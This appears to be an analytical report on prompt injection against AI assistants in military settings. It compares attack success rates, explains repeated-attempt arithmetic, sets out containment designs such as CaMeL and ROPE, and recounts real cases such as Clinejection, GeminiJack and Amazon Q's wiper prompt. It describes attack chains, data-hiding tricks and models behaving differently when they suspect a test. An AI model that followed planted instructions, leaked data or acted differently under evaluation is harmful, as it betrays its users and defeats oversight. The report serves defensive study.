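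None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Fable 5.2 might do better in coding simply because it hands less work to Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's did in early testing, though Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked ones.

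The figures are also a poor guide to the Pentagon's chatbots, because its GenAI.mil platform uses Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok but no Claude models. Government versions may also have different safeguards from the commercial versions that Gray Swan tested.

### Why companies' figures cannot be compared directly

A company that reports a 1% attack success rate has not necessarily built a safer model than one that reports 10%, because one may count successful attempts and the other may count scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Against Fable 5.1, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts and at least once in 95% of scenarios. The companies also choose different tasks, allow different numbers of attempts, and may test either the bare model or the product with all its safeguards.

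Even a shared test can be uneven. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection-specific safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Models that contestants attacked directly also tend to score worse, because the contestants tailored their texts to those models. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets in those competitions. This is sensible, but it means the attacks in the comparison were written for other models.

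Gray Swan discovered that some earlier Claude results labelled as being without extended reasoning had used it. Anthropic corrected the settings for the new card, but a reader comparing it with older cards could mistake the effect of the correction for a change in the models.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 63% when *p* = 1% and *n* = 100. To reach 95%, the attacker needs roughly 3/*p* attempts, or about 300 at a 1% success rate and 3,000 at 0.1%. If a developer makes a model ten times harder to fool, the attacker can therefore compensate by sending ten times as many emails, which costs little.

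The probes in Anthropic's safeguards, for example, cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 57% of attempts to 13%. But when the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, only two fewer than without the probes.

Success rates often rise more slowly over repeated attacks than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and 63% after 100, compared with the 38% and 99% expected from independent attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, acting as an agent operating a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was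 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, though independent attempts would have made at least one success nearly certain.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per attempt in half of all scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in about 43% of scenarios, not the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% chance, and can never exceed 50%. The average success rate per attempt is therefore little help in judging whether a particular military system is in the vulnerable half.

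Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' search, each attempt uses the result of the last one, so later attempts are more likely to succeed and the formula underestimates the danger.

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make discovery more likely, and discovery can end the attack. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and each failure has a probability *d* of exposing the attacker, the chance of succeeding before exposure is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. When *p* is 1% and defenders notice one failure in a hundred, the attacker has about an even chance. If they notice one failure in ten, the chance falls to 9%. An army can gain a great deal by recording and investigating failed injections, even if its model is no harder to fool.

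That protection is weaker against a state that rehearses on the same commercial model, because the army never sees the attempts that fail in rehearsal. The state will not know the army's exact instructions, tools or filters, so a text that works in rehearsal may still fail against the army's system. But the state may need only a few live attempts, each with a much better chance of success than the published average.

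### What low rates mean against a patient state

Low attack success rates show that a criminal who copies an old attack and sends it to an agent running one of the best models will usually fail. This protection is useful because many attackers will be of this kind. The rates are much weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service that can spend months on one target. For that threat, the stronger coding attacker is probably a better guide than the list of past competition attacks. Anthropic calls that attacker highly permissive because its makers optimised it on the same scenarios used in the test, but a state that had stolen or guessed the details of a military system could do something similar.

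The tests also cover only some of the harms that matter to armed forces. Gray Swan's scenarios on past competition attacks involve irreversible actions such as stealing data, destroying it or moving money. An injection that makes a chatbot leave one enemy unit out of a summary involves none of these. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that subtle changes to a task are harder to catch than attempts to replace it.

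Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful with strange instructions when it suspects a test, the measured rate of successful injections will be too low. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

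Zero successes in a few thousand attempts would not rule out an attack that occasionally works, either. If an attack worked once in 1,000 attempts on average, there would still be about a 6% chance that 2,826 independent attempts would all fail. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can at most fail to break a defence, so no number of failed attacks can prove it sound.

Training can make models much harder to hijack, but not yet reliably enough for an army to depend on it against a capable state. The attack success rate against Opus 5 jumped from 2.68% to 90.93% when it faced a better attacker. More convincing evidence would require a test that gave outside attackers full details of a complete system, including any older model that takes over blocked requests, and months to revise their attacks. They would also need to try tampering with tasks as well as giving orders. If their success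 rate stayed near zero as they added people and computing power, and a new team did no better, commanders would have good reason to trust the model with more.

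## Does limiting a chatbot's access contain the damage?

Training cannot yet keep out a capable attacker, so many security engineers plan for injections that succeed. Their approach, containment, limits what a chatbot or agent can read and do so that a hijacked one causes little harm. Speaking to Defense News, Caspi recommended restricting users' access to data as well as the assistant's. David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model, in ordinary code that applies the same rule however persuasive the text is. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk.

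### A headquarters assistant with no limits

In a hypothetical case, an assistant at a military headquarters can read outside email, search internal files and send messages. A shipping contractor emails the arrival dates of some vehicles, and a staff officer asks the assistant to check them against the unit's movement plan and send the logistics officer a note about any differences. But an attacker has hidden an instruction in the contractor's email for the assistant to send the movement plan to an outside address as well.

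Without limits on access, one model handles the whole task. It reads the email, which puts the hidden text in the same string as the officer's request. It finds the movement plan the officer wanted, then requests two messages, one to the logistics officer and one to the attacker. The software sends both because the assistant has permission to send messages. The message to the logistics officer is accurate, so nobody has a reason to look further.

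The assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions for theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an AI industry group, gives a similar example and suggests removing at least one of the three. The headquarters could accept email only from trusted senders, limit which files the assistant can search, or let it write only to approved recipients. A list of approved recipients would have been an easy way to stop this theft, but it would also stop the assistant from answering any contractor not on the list.

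### Lowering privileges to match the text

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. For example, a contractor can email the headquarters but cannot search its files or write messages in an officer's name, so the assistant should not be able to do either while it is reading the contractor's email.

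Applied literally, the rule prevents the assistant from finishing its task. It could report the dates in the email, but the officer would have to look up the plan. Searching the files first would not help, because the plan would then be in the model's input when it read the hostile text. If the text came from an enemy, who has no privileges, the model could only write an answer.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

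Splitting the work between two models is a way to keep most of the rule's protection and still finish the job. Willison proposed this in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025. In the headquarters example, CaMeL would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the officer's request and a description of the available tools, but never the email or the files. It writes a short program: fetch the contractor's email, extract the dates, find the movement plan, compare the two, and send the result to the logistics officer.
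2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. When a step requires somebody to understand untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The interpreter stores the answer under a label, and the planning model never sees it.
3. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. A comparison that draws on the movement plan inherits the plan's restrictions.
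4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the data against the organisation's policies and blocks the call if it breaks one.

The hidden text in the email reaches only the second model, which may well follow it but can't send anything. The program contains one message, to the logistics officer, and the email can't add another.

If the officer had asked for a reply to the contractor, the program would contain a legitimate message to an outsider, and the hidden text could cause the second model to put the movement plan in it. Separating the models does not prevent this, but the policy check does, because the interpreter has a record that part of the reply came from the plan and that the contractor is not allowed to read the plan.

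Much therefore depends on the policies. When researchers reran CaMeL for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) with the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, the interpreter blocked every attack. Two further attacks succeeded without the checks when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In response, the planning model wrote a program that could run any tool the file specified.

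### What the separation costs

CaMeL's security results are far better than those of the trained models and detectors, but it fails at many ordinary tasks. Researchers usually measure both on AgentDojo, a test with 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and a set of planted instructions. In the rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. In *Kairos* (2026), 0.4% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 40% of the tasks, while the same agent without a defence completed more than 80%. Both papers promote rival systems, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL for its best score.

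Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) were extending CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, so they had more reason to get it working well. On a test of multi-step professional work, CaMeL still reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code that handles an email or a database record it will never see, and stronger models are better at this. The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output format, which an organisation has to write once for each tool.

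Another drawback, which better models will not remove, is that a plan fixed in advance cannot respond to surprises. If the contractor's email said that the dates were in an attachment, the program might have no step for opening it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy partway through. Headquarters work probably requires this more often, so the published figures may understate CaMeL's drawbacks for an army.

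In return, the protection does not depend on how the attacker phrases things. Rewording can change what the second model writes, but it cannot add a step to a finished program, so adaptive attacks are much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) revises its attacks to suit the defence in use, yet they succeeded against CaMeL less than 7% of the time on every model tested.

### When one assistant instructs another

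CaMeL's designers intended it for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to each of three connected agents and found that an attacker could still hijack the group. In their test, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague called Julie on Slack, but the researchers had planted a request in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

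The planted request did not change the first agent's program or the coordinator's. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted request, into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole text as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data out. The headquarters assistant would have the same weakness if it passed its notes to a separate agent for sending. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of such agents has this flaw if at least one tool returns untrusted text.

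Their solution gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two channels. Adding the second channel lowered the task completion rate by about three more percentage points. However, the attacks were not adaptive, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the test was not hard for the newest models.

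### Simpler designs and later ones

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They instead ask which useful agents people can build safely now, and propose six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

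| Pattern | How it works | In the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | It could forward the email but not compare any dates |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | The email cannot add a message but can change what the note says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as a number | A hostile email can falsify only its own entry |
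| Dual model | One model plans and a second, without tools, reads | The planner handles the email's contents only as a labelled value |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Software can trace and check each value |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | This helps only if the officer pasted hostile text into the request |

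An organisation can mix these patterns. The headquarters might use a map-reduce design to pull dates from hundreds of shipping emails and reserve CaMeL for requests that involve the movement plan.

Later systems are designed to recover some of the lost flexibility. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan but checks where the sensitive details of each action came from. A recipient's address, for example, might have to come from the officer's own request, an authenticated sender whom the officer named, or a protected record such as a log of past transactions. The attacker's address appears only in the body of an email, so the software would refuse to send anything to it.

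On AgentDyn, a test that gives agents less predictable tasks, GPT-4o-mini with no defence completed 46.7% of the tasks, and 49.6% of the attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of the tasks, and 0.3% of the attacks succeeded. With Progent, an earlier system that writes its rules from the user's request alone, it completed only 6.7% of the tasks.

ROPE assumes that attackers cannot forge an authenticated identity. But a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the contractor's mailbox could send emails with the contractor's real credentials. If the officer had told the assistant to send the note to whatever address the contractor gave, ROPE would accept an address supplied by the attacker.

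Xiang and colleagues think some security decisions are too complicated for fixed rules and will need a model's judgement. They would let a model judge whether a change of plan looks malicious, but show it only a short structured description, never the raw email. This gives an attacker much less room to persuade the model, though the attacker might still be able to influence the description.

### Asking a person to approve

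The headquarters could instead keep its unrestricted assistant and have the officer approve every message. The hijacked assistant would show the officer two messages, and an attentive officer would notice the outside address on the second and refuse it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this fairly easy for someone at a desk, because the officer asked for a message and expects to see one. Reviewing messages by voice or on a watch would be much harder.

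Messages that stay inside the headquarters also need the check, because an attacker might want the assistant to write to a colleague in the officer's name, asking them to approve a risky change or ignore a security alert. Even a careful reader can miss an attack, because an injection can make the assistant encode secrets in characters that do not appear on the screen. The officer then approves what looks like an ordinary reply.

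The bigger problem is that officers may get into the habit of approving requests. If the assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and an attack arrives once every 20 working days, the officer will approve about 800 harmless requests for every hostile one that arrives. The Frontier Model Forum worries that users who click through such requests create only the illusion of oversight, and AI Now discourages using agents in hurried settings partly for this reason.

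Asking the officer fewer questions should help. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the user confirm a set of rules before the agent reads anything untrusted. The officer might let the assistant open a particular email and folder and write only to the logistics officer. Software then enforces the rules, and the officer decides only unclear cases. ClawGuard blocked every attack in three standard tests, although the unprotected models already blocked at least 93% of them. Against hostile add-on files, which are harder to spot, it raised the average share blocked from 57% to 87%.

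Some systems rely on a person being present. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent that had to wait for approval of certain actions had a task completion rate 8.6 percentage points lower than an unrestricted one. But the researchers simulated the approvals, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a real officer, who can get bored, would approve the wrong thing.

Xiang and colleagues also want people to decide ambiguous cases, such as whether an agent should install a software package that a web page recommends. They note that people often follow instructions from the internet without checking them, so the person may do no better than the agent. Approval is most useful when the reviewer can see something the attacker does not control. A screen showing the officer the recipient's address and the source file for each sentence would help more than the assistant's own explanation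 of why the message was necessary.

### What Ask Sage restricts

Ask Sage, the tool that Defense News gave as an example of containment, mainly limits which documents the model sees. The commercial model is not trained on Army files. According to Ask Sage's documentation, staff load documents into collections called datasets, label each one as unclassified or controlled unclassified information, and choose which datasets a question may draw on. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. Defense News reported that Ask Sage also isolates Army data from users' prompts and outside sources.

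*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) illustrates the benefit of limiting access with the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. The analyst's assistant has no reports on Chinese military technology in its library, so neither a question nor an injection could extract them. Many secure systems also erase each session when it ends, which should stop a hostile instruction from lasting into the next one. But a restricted assistant is less useful. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German that an assistant given too little information can't do its job, while one given enough "knows too much."

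The officer at the headquarters would select the dataset containing the movement plan. The hidden text could not make the assistant retrieve personnel files or another unit's plans, so the attacker could steal much less than before. But the attacker could still steal the movement plan, which was the target, because the assistant needs it for this task.

Whether limiting an injected chatbot's access contains the damage, as Caspi suggested, depends on how customers configure the product. Ask Sage's *Data & AI Tools* describes a switch for live web search, an agent that researches across both the web and the user's datasets, and connections to other tools. With web search on, the model handles private data and strangers' text at the same time, and a hijacked model could hide stolen information in a search query or a web address. Ask Sage's *Data Organization* says a user can share a dataset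 with everyone in the organisation by pressing one button. The Army may disable some of these features in its own version.

Ask Sage has also expanded beyond answering questions. In February 2026 it began selling agents that carry out multi-step work and keep their context between sessions, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Ask Sage Unveils OHaaS for Secure OpenClaw Deployment*. It advertises strong isolation for these agents, but an agent that keeps its context loses the protection of having each session erased.

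Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how well Ask Sage withstands prompt injection. The public evidence consists of the company's descriptions, official approvals and a satisfied customer's opinion. AWS, which lists the product for sale, advertises "label-based access control". Breaking Defense (2025) reported the company's claim that the government had authorised it for secret and top-secret data. Such approvals are valuable because they mean officials have reviewed how a cloud service protects data, but they do not show what happens when the model reads a hostile document.

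The Army clearly trusts its Ask Sage workspace. *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (U.S. Army) describes a contract worth up to $49 million over five years. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had blocked NIPRGPT, an older chatbot from the Air Force Research Laboratory, in favour of Ask Sage because it was uncomfortable with how securely NIPRGPT handled personal information and sensitive contract data. That is a reasonable basis for choosing between products, but it is not a finding about prompt injection.

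Even a good test of Ask Sage from 2025 would now be out of date. BigBear.ai has rebuilt the platform since buying Ask Sage and is retiring the name for Pentagon customers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage*.

### Leaks through permitted channels

Containment blocks forbidden actions, so attackers look for ways to do harm with permitted ones. For example, a system that fixes the assistant's steps in advance but does not track data would let the assistant send the contractor the reply the officer wanted, with parts of the movement plan hidden in it. CaMeL's policies can block that reply, but they would also block an honest one that mentioned the unit's preferred delivery date, if that date came from the movement plan. Somebody has to decide which facts may be sent, and a rule strict enough to prevent every leak would also block much of the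 correspondence.

An attacker can also choose between steps that the plan already contains. Suppose the officer had said, "If the contractor reports a delay, tell the drivers to stand down." The planning model would write both outcomes into the program, and a false report of a delay would trigger the order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They do not count it as a breach, because the user authorised both branches, but the drivers would still receive an order based on a false report.

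Agents that operate a computer through its screen may be especially exposed, because almost everything they do depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to such agents and adds models that check the screenshot and the page's underlying code. These checks struggled to catch fake cookie notices without also rejecting harmless pages, and an attack on the image itself got past them.

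Some information can leak regardless of what a message contains. If the officer told the assistant to answer the contractor only when the plan had room for an early delivery, any reply would reveal that the plan had room for one. Ma and colleagues exclude such side channels from what ROPE protects against. They hardly matter to most businesses, but an intelligence service may learn a lot from many small hints.

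### A slanted summary needs no forbidden action

Suppose, finally, that the attacker wants to disrupt the move rather than steal the movement plan. The vehicles will dock four days late, and the attacker uses hidden text to instruct the assistant to report that the dates agree. Under CaMeL, the planning model writes the same program as before. The second model reads the email and the plan, follows the hidden instruction, and reports no differences. The interpreter finds no secret going to the wrong person, and the officer approves a short note that looks sensible and is addressed to the right colleague. The drivers then go to an empty dock, even though all the safeguards worked as designed.

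If the contractor had lied about the dates without an injection, the logistics officer would have seen them in the note as the contractor's claim and could have judged how far to trust them. The injection corrupts the assistant's comparison, so the officer receives the result as the assistant's own conclusion. If the same model had read ten other emails in the same step, the hidden text could also have distorted its output about those emails.

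Among the researchers who build these systems, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a model without tools can still produce text the attacker controls, and Ma and colleagues exclude replies that mislead the user from ROPE's scope. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo therefore mostly shows that the attacks failed to make the agent take the actions the attacker wanted.

CaMeL's own AgentDojo results are a small example of how hard the problem is to measure. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, attackers had two recorded successes. In one, the user had told the agent to pay a bill as a document directed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the test counted this as a successful attack because the planted phrase appeared in the answer. Searching for particular words cannot distinguish an assistant reporting a claim from one endorsing it, and neither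 can tracking where the words came from.

This failure matters most in intelligence analysis and decision support, where the assistant produces a judgement, such as which of 30 reports deserve attention or whether an enemy unit has moved. Software can check the amount and the account before an agent pays an invoice, but no permission system can detect a wrong judgement. The analyst could check by reading all 30 reports, but the assistant was supposed to make that unnecessary. Other people also rely on the judgement, and by the time it reaches a commander as one line in a briefing, few of them will have seen the original reports.

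The analyst's assistant also has to read what the enemy writes, and an isolated network would not protect it from text that the analysts themselves bring in. Ask Sage says that users can see which sources informed each answer. This helps an analyst check a claim in a summary, but information the summary omits has no citation to follow. The exposure could be wide because, according to a company announcement in the National Law Review, the platform would be provided to every combatant command and the Joint Staff for "mission-critical operations".

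The map-reduce pattern offers partial protection. If a separate model reads each of the 30 reports and returns only an estimate of the enemy's strength, a hostile report can falsify only its own estimate. Ordinary code can then take the median, which one false figure will hardly move. The attack then amounts to ordinary false reporting, which intelligence services have long experience with. But the method works only for questions with short, fixed answers. If a commander asks what the enemy intends, a person or model has to read the reports together. Even for questions that suit the method, an enemy who can plant 16 of the 30 reports controls the median.

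Spot checks would catch some of the rest. If staff compared one summary in 20 with its sources and always noticed a slant, they would have a 5% chance of catching any single slanted summary. If an attacker slanted 14 summaries, the chance of catching at least one would be about even. Spot checks are therefore better at exposing a long campaign than at stopping a single false summary just before an operation.

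David C advises organisations to log what their models do and investigate failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. A blocked message to an outside address would warn the headquarters of an attempted attack. But an attacker who only wants to change the wording of a summary doesn't need a forbidden tool call, so the log would show the assistant doing what its user asked.

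## What attackers have done so far

The public record of prompt injection is probably incomplete, because some attacks, such as those that slant a summary, leave little trace. Most known cases are demonstrations by researchers, who attacked a product and then told its maker. Real attackers have planted thousands of mostly crude instructions on web pages and caused a few incidents that reached users. There is almost no public evidence that any state has hijacked someone else's chatbot.

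### What researchers have shown to be possible

The Defense News article mentioned two recent demonstrations, against Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's Atlas browser. The table lists three later ones, and no victims have been reported for any of them.

| Product | Route in | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2025 | Not reported | Could have let attackers steal emails and other data | Not reported |
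| ChatGPT Atlas, 2025 | Hidden commands in a document about horses | The browser gave the attacker's answer instead of an analysis | Not reported |
| Gemini Enterprise ("GeminiJack") | Instructions in shared documents or calendar entries | Sent company data to an outside server | Google separated the assistant from a related search product |
| Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | Another browser extension fakes a click | Claude starts tasks that read the user's email, documents and calendar | Partial |
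| Manus, autumn 2026 | Disguised code in an email | The agent ran the researchers' harmless program | Patched |

Of these cases, GeminiJack is the closest to the headquarters assistant. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, the hostile instructions took effect when a search retrieved the document containing them. An employee could therefore trigger the theft by asking an ordinary question about company files. Google responded with containment rather than training, by changing how its products fit together.

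Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it doesn't check that the click is real. Manifold Security showed that another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that this was one of four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days. Another involved poisoned memory, and AI Now's Friendly Fire came out in the same month.

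The attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser that can run a script on Claude's website. By default, the user must also approve the task, but users can turn off this approval step. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic limited outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks, but the gap was still open eight versions later, according to The Hacker News (2026). Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports the researchers' complaint that the patch restricted the tasks an extension could request without restricting which extensions could request them.

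This attack exploits the software around Claude, which accepts a forged request as the user's own. Better model training would not help because the attack doesn't rely on hidden text to deceive the model, but a simple check on the click might.

The Manus case shows that a warning can come too late. Salt Labs, another security company, emailed hidden instructions to an account that the Manus agent could read. Manus began to carry them out, then detected the danger and told the owner. The researchers rewrote the instructions in an obscure form of code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus ran the code while trying to decode it and notified the owner only afterwards.

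A demonstration proves that an attack worked on one version of one product, often under conditions the researcher chose, but not that anyone else has tried it. Still, the number of demonstrations gives some indication of how hard they are to produce. In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger set out to publish one report a day on flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) records that by mid-month Rehberger had covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. If one person could do that, an intelligence service with a dozen staff could presumably have done it too.

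### Hostile instructions on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion web pages each. Google's researchers looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each piece of text belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches came from articles that explain prompt injection.

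The rest were mainly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and notices telling AI systems to stay away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data, and others told an agent to delete every file on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and saw little use of the better techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

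Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive. It found confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Those pages belonged to 285 hosts out of nearly 25 million. Adding results from two search services that look for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted these by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

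| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Make it produce random numbers |
| Protect data from reuse | 4,093 | Forbid training on the page |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Ask any AI to include a telltale word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace the task with another |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Allow only positive reviews |
| Steal information | 13 | Ask for hidden instructions or secrets |

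Site owners had written about four-fifths of the injections in the archive, often to keep out software that collects web pages for AI companies. The archive also contained real cases of the recruiter's problem, with 48 injections that promoted job candidates.

Few of the injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing the injections, 5,200 times in all. Smaller models reading plain text obeyed most often, 8% of the time. When the models received the page with its structure intact, they obeyed between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time.

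These figures are good evidence that an AI agent browsing the web rarely meets a capable attack, but weaker evidence that capable attackers are rare, because both studies began by searching for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963 phrases, mostly variations of instructions telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. That search would have missed an injection that only misstated a refund rule, like those Zhang and colleagues tested.

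A spy who wanted one headquarters' movement plan would also be more likely to email instructions to that headquarters than to post them on the open web. No public archive would hold a copy of that email.

### Criminals' attempts and the tools they can buy

Some criminals have put in more effort. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI system checking the advertisement to approve it. The attacker repeated the instructions 24 times, using disguises such as invisible characters, several languages and text that appeared only after the page had loaded, and labelled some of these methods in the code.

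Unit 42 believes this was the first real attempt of its kind to be reported, but knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled a working ad checker. It also found pages that tried to make agents buy a subscription, delete a database or crash the computer they ran on. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text pushing AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

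Criminals have also targeted defenders. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) says that in March 2026 the company's researchers found programs on its hosting platform that carried hidden instructions for its AI detection system.

The attempts may soon require less skill. Around the end of July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools for sale on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that already contain injections. Calendar invitations are the cleverest of these because some calendars add an event before the recipient accepts it. An assistant asked to summarise the week might then read the attacker's text even if the user has opened nothing. One example instructed the assistant to upload data and then delete the instructions.

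Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read the text in one of the PDFs, because of where the seller had placed that text. The company had not seen criminals use even the simple hidden-text method regularly or on a large scale, and said that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research. It suspected that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well. This assessment is more credible because Proofpoint sells email security and would gain from making the threat sound worse.

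The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit that advises state and local governments, published *Prompt Injections* in March 2026. The paper says attackers are "already testing" injections to steal information, gain access and disable AI systems. It attributes this to open-source reporting, not to a separate count of attacks on the center's members. Several of its examples, including GeminiJack, are researchers' demonstrations.

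The paper is more useful for gauging exposure to attacks. It cites a 2025 survey in which 82% of 51 state and territorial chief information officers said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

### Incidents that reached real users

**Amazon Q, July 2025.** Somebody altered Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, by adding a prompt with instructions to delete files, shut down servers in Amazon's cloud and remove stored data. A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the product's public code on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The altered version went out four days later.

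An attacker put malicious code into Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to an access token with too many permissions. It says a syntax error prevented the code from running, and tells customers to replace version 1.84.0 with 1.85.0. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times over its lifetime, but AWS does not say how many received the altered version. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* says the attacker reportedly meant the attack as a warning about Amazon's security. Amazon found no harm to customers.

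The attacker did break in, but the injection had no known victims. The method was unusual because the attacker changed the product itself instead of hiding text in something it would read. Even a model that perfectly ranked instructions by their source might have followed these, because they seemed to come from its developer.

**Cline, February 2026.** Cline is another AI tool for programmers, and its makers had announced five million installations. In December 2025 they set up an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the problem reports users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went directly into the prompt of the agent, which could run commands.

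The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger and explained it in *Clinejection* (2026). The attack has four steps:

1. A report's title persuades the agent to install a program, which runs the attacker's code.
2. That code fills a temporary store with junk until GitHub discards the legitimate files there.
3. It puts tampered files in their place.
4. The process that publishes Cline's nightly version loads those files, and the attacker takes the credentials for releasing software under Cline's name.

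The agent could only read Cline's code and write replies to reports. But it shared the temporary store with a much more powerful process, so these limits did not contain the attack. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and the agent obeyed every time. In Gray Swan's test, a single strong attack on the same model had succeeded only 4.7% of the time. Khan does not say how many attempts he made, but the contrast suggests that a published average is a poor guide to the risk in one badly configured system.

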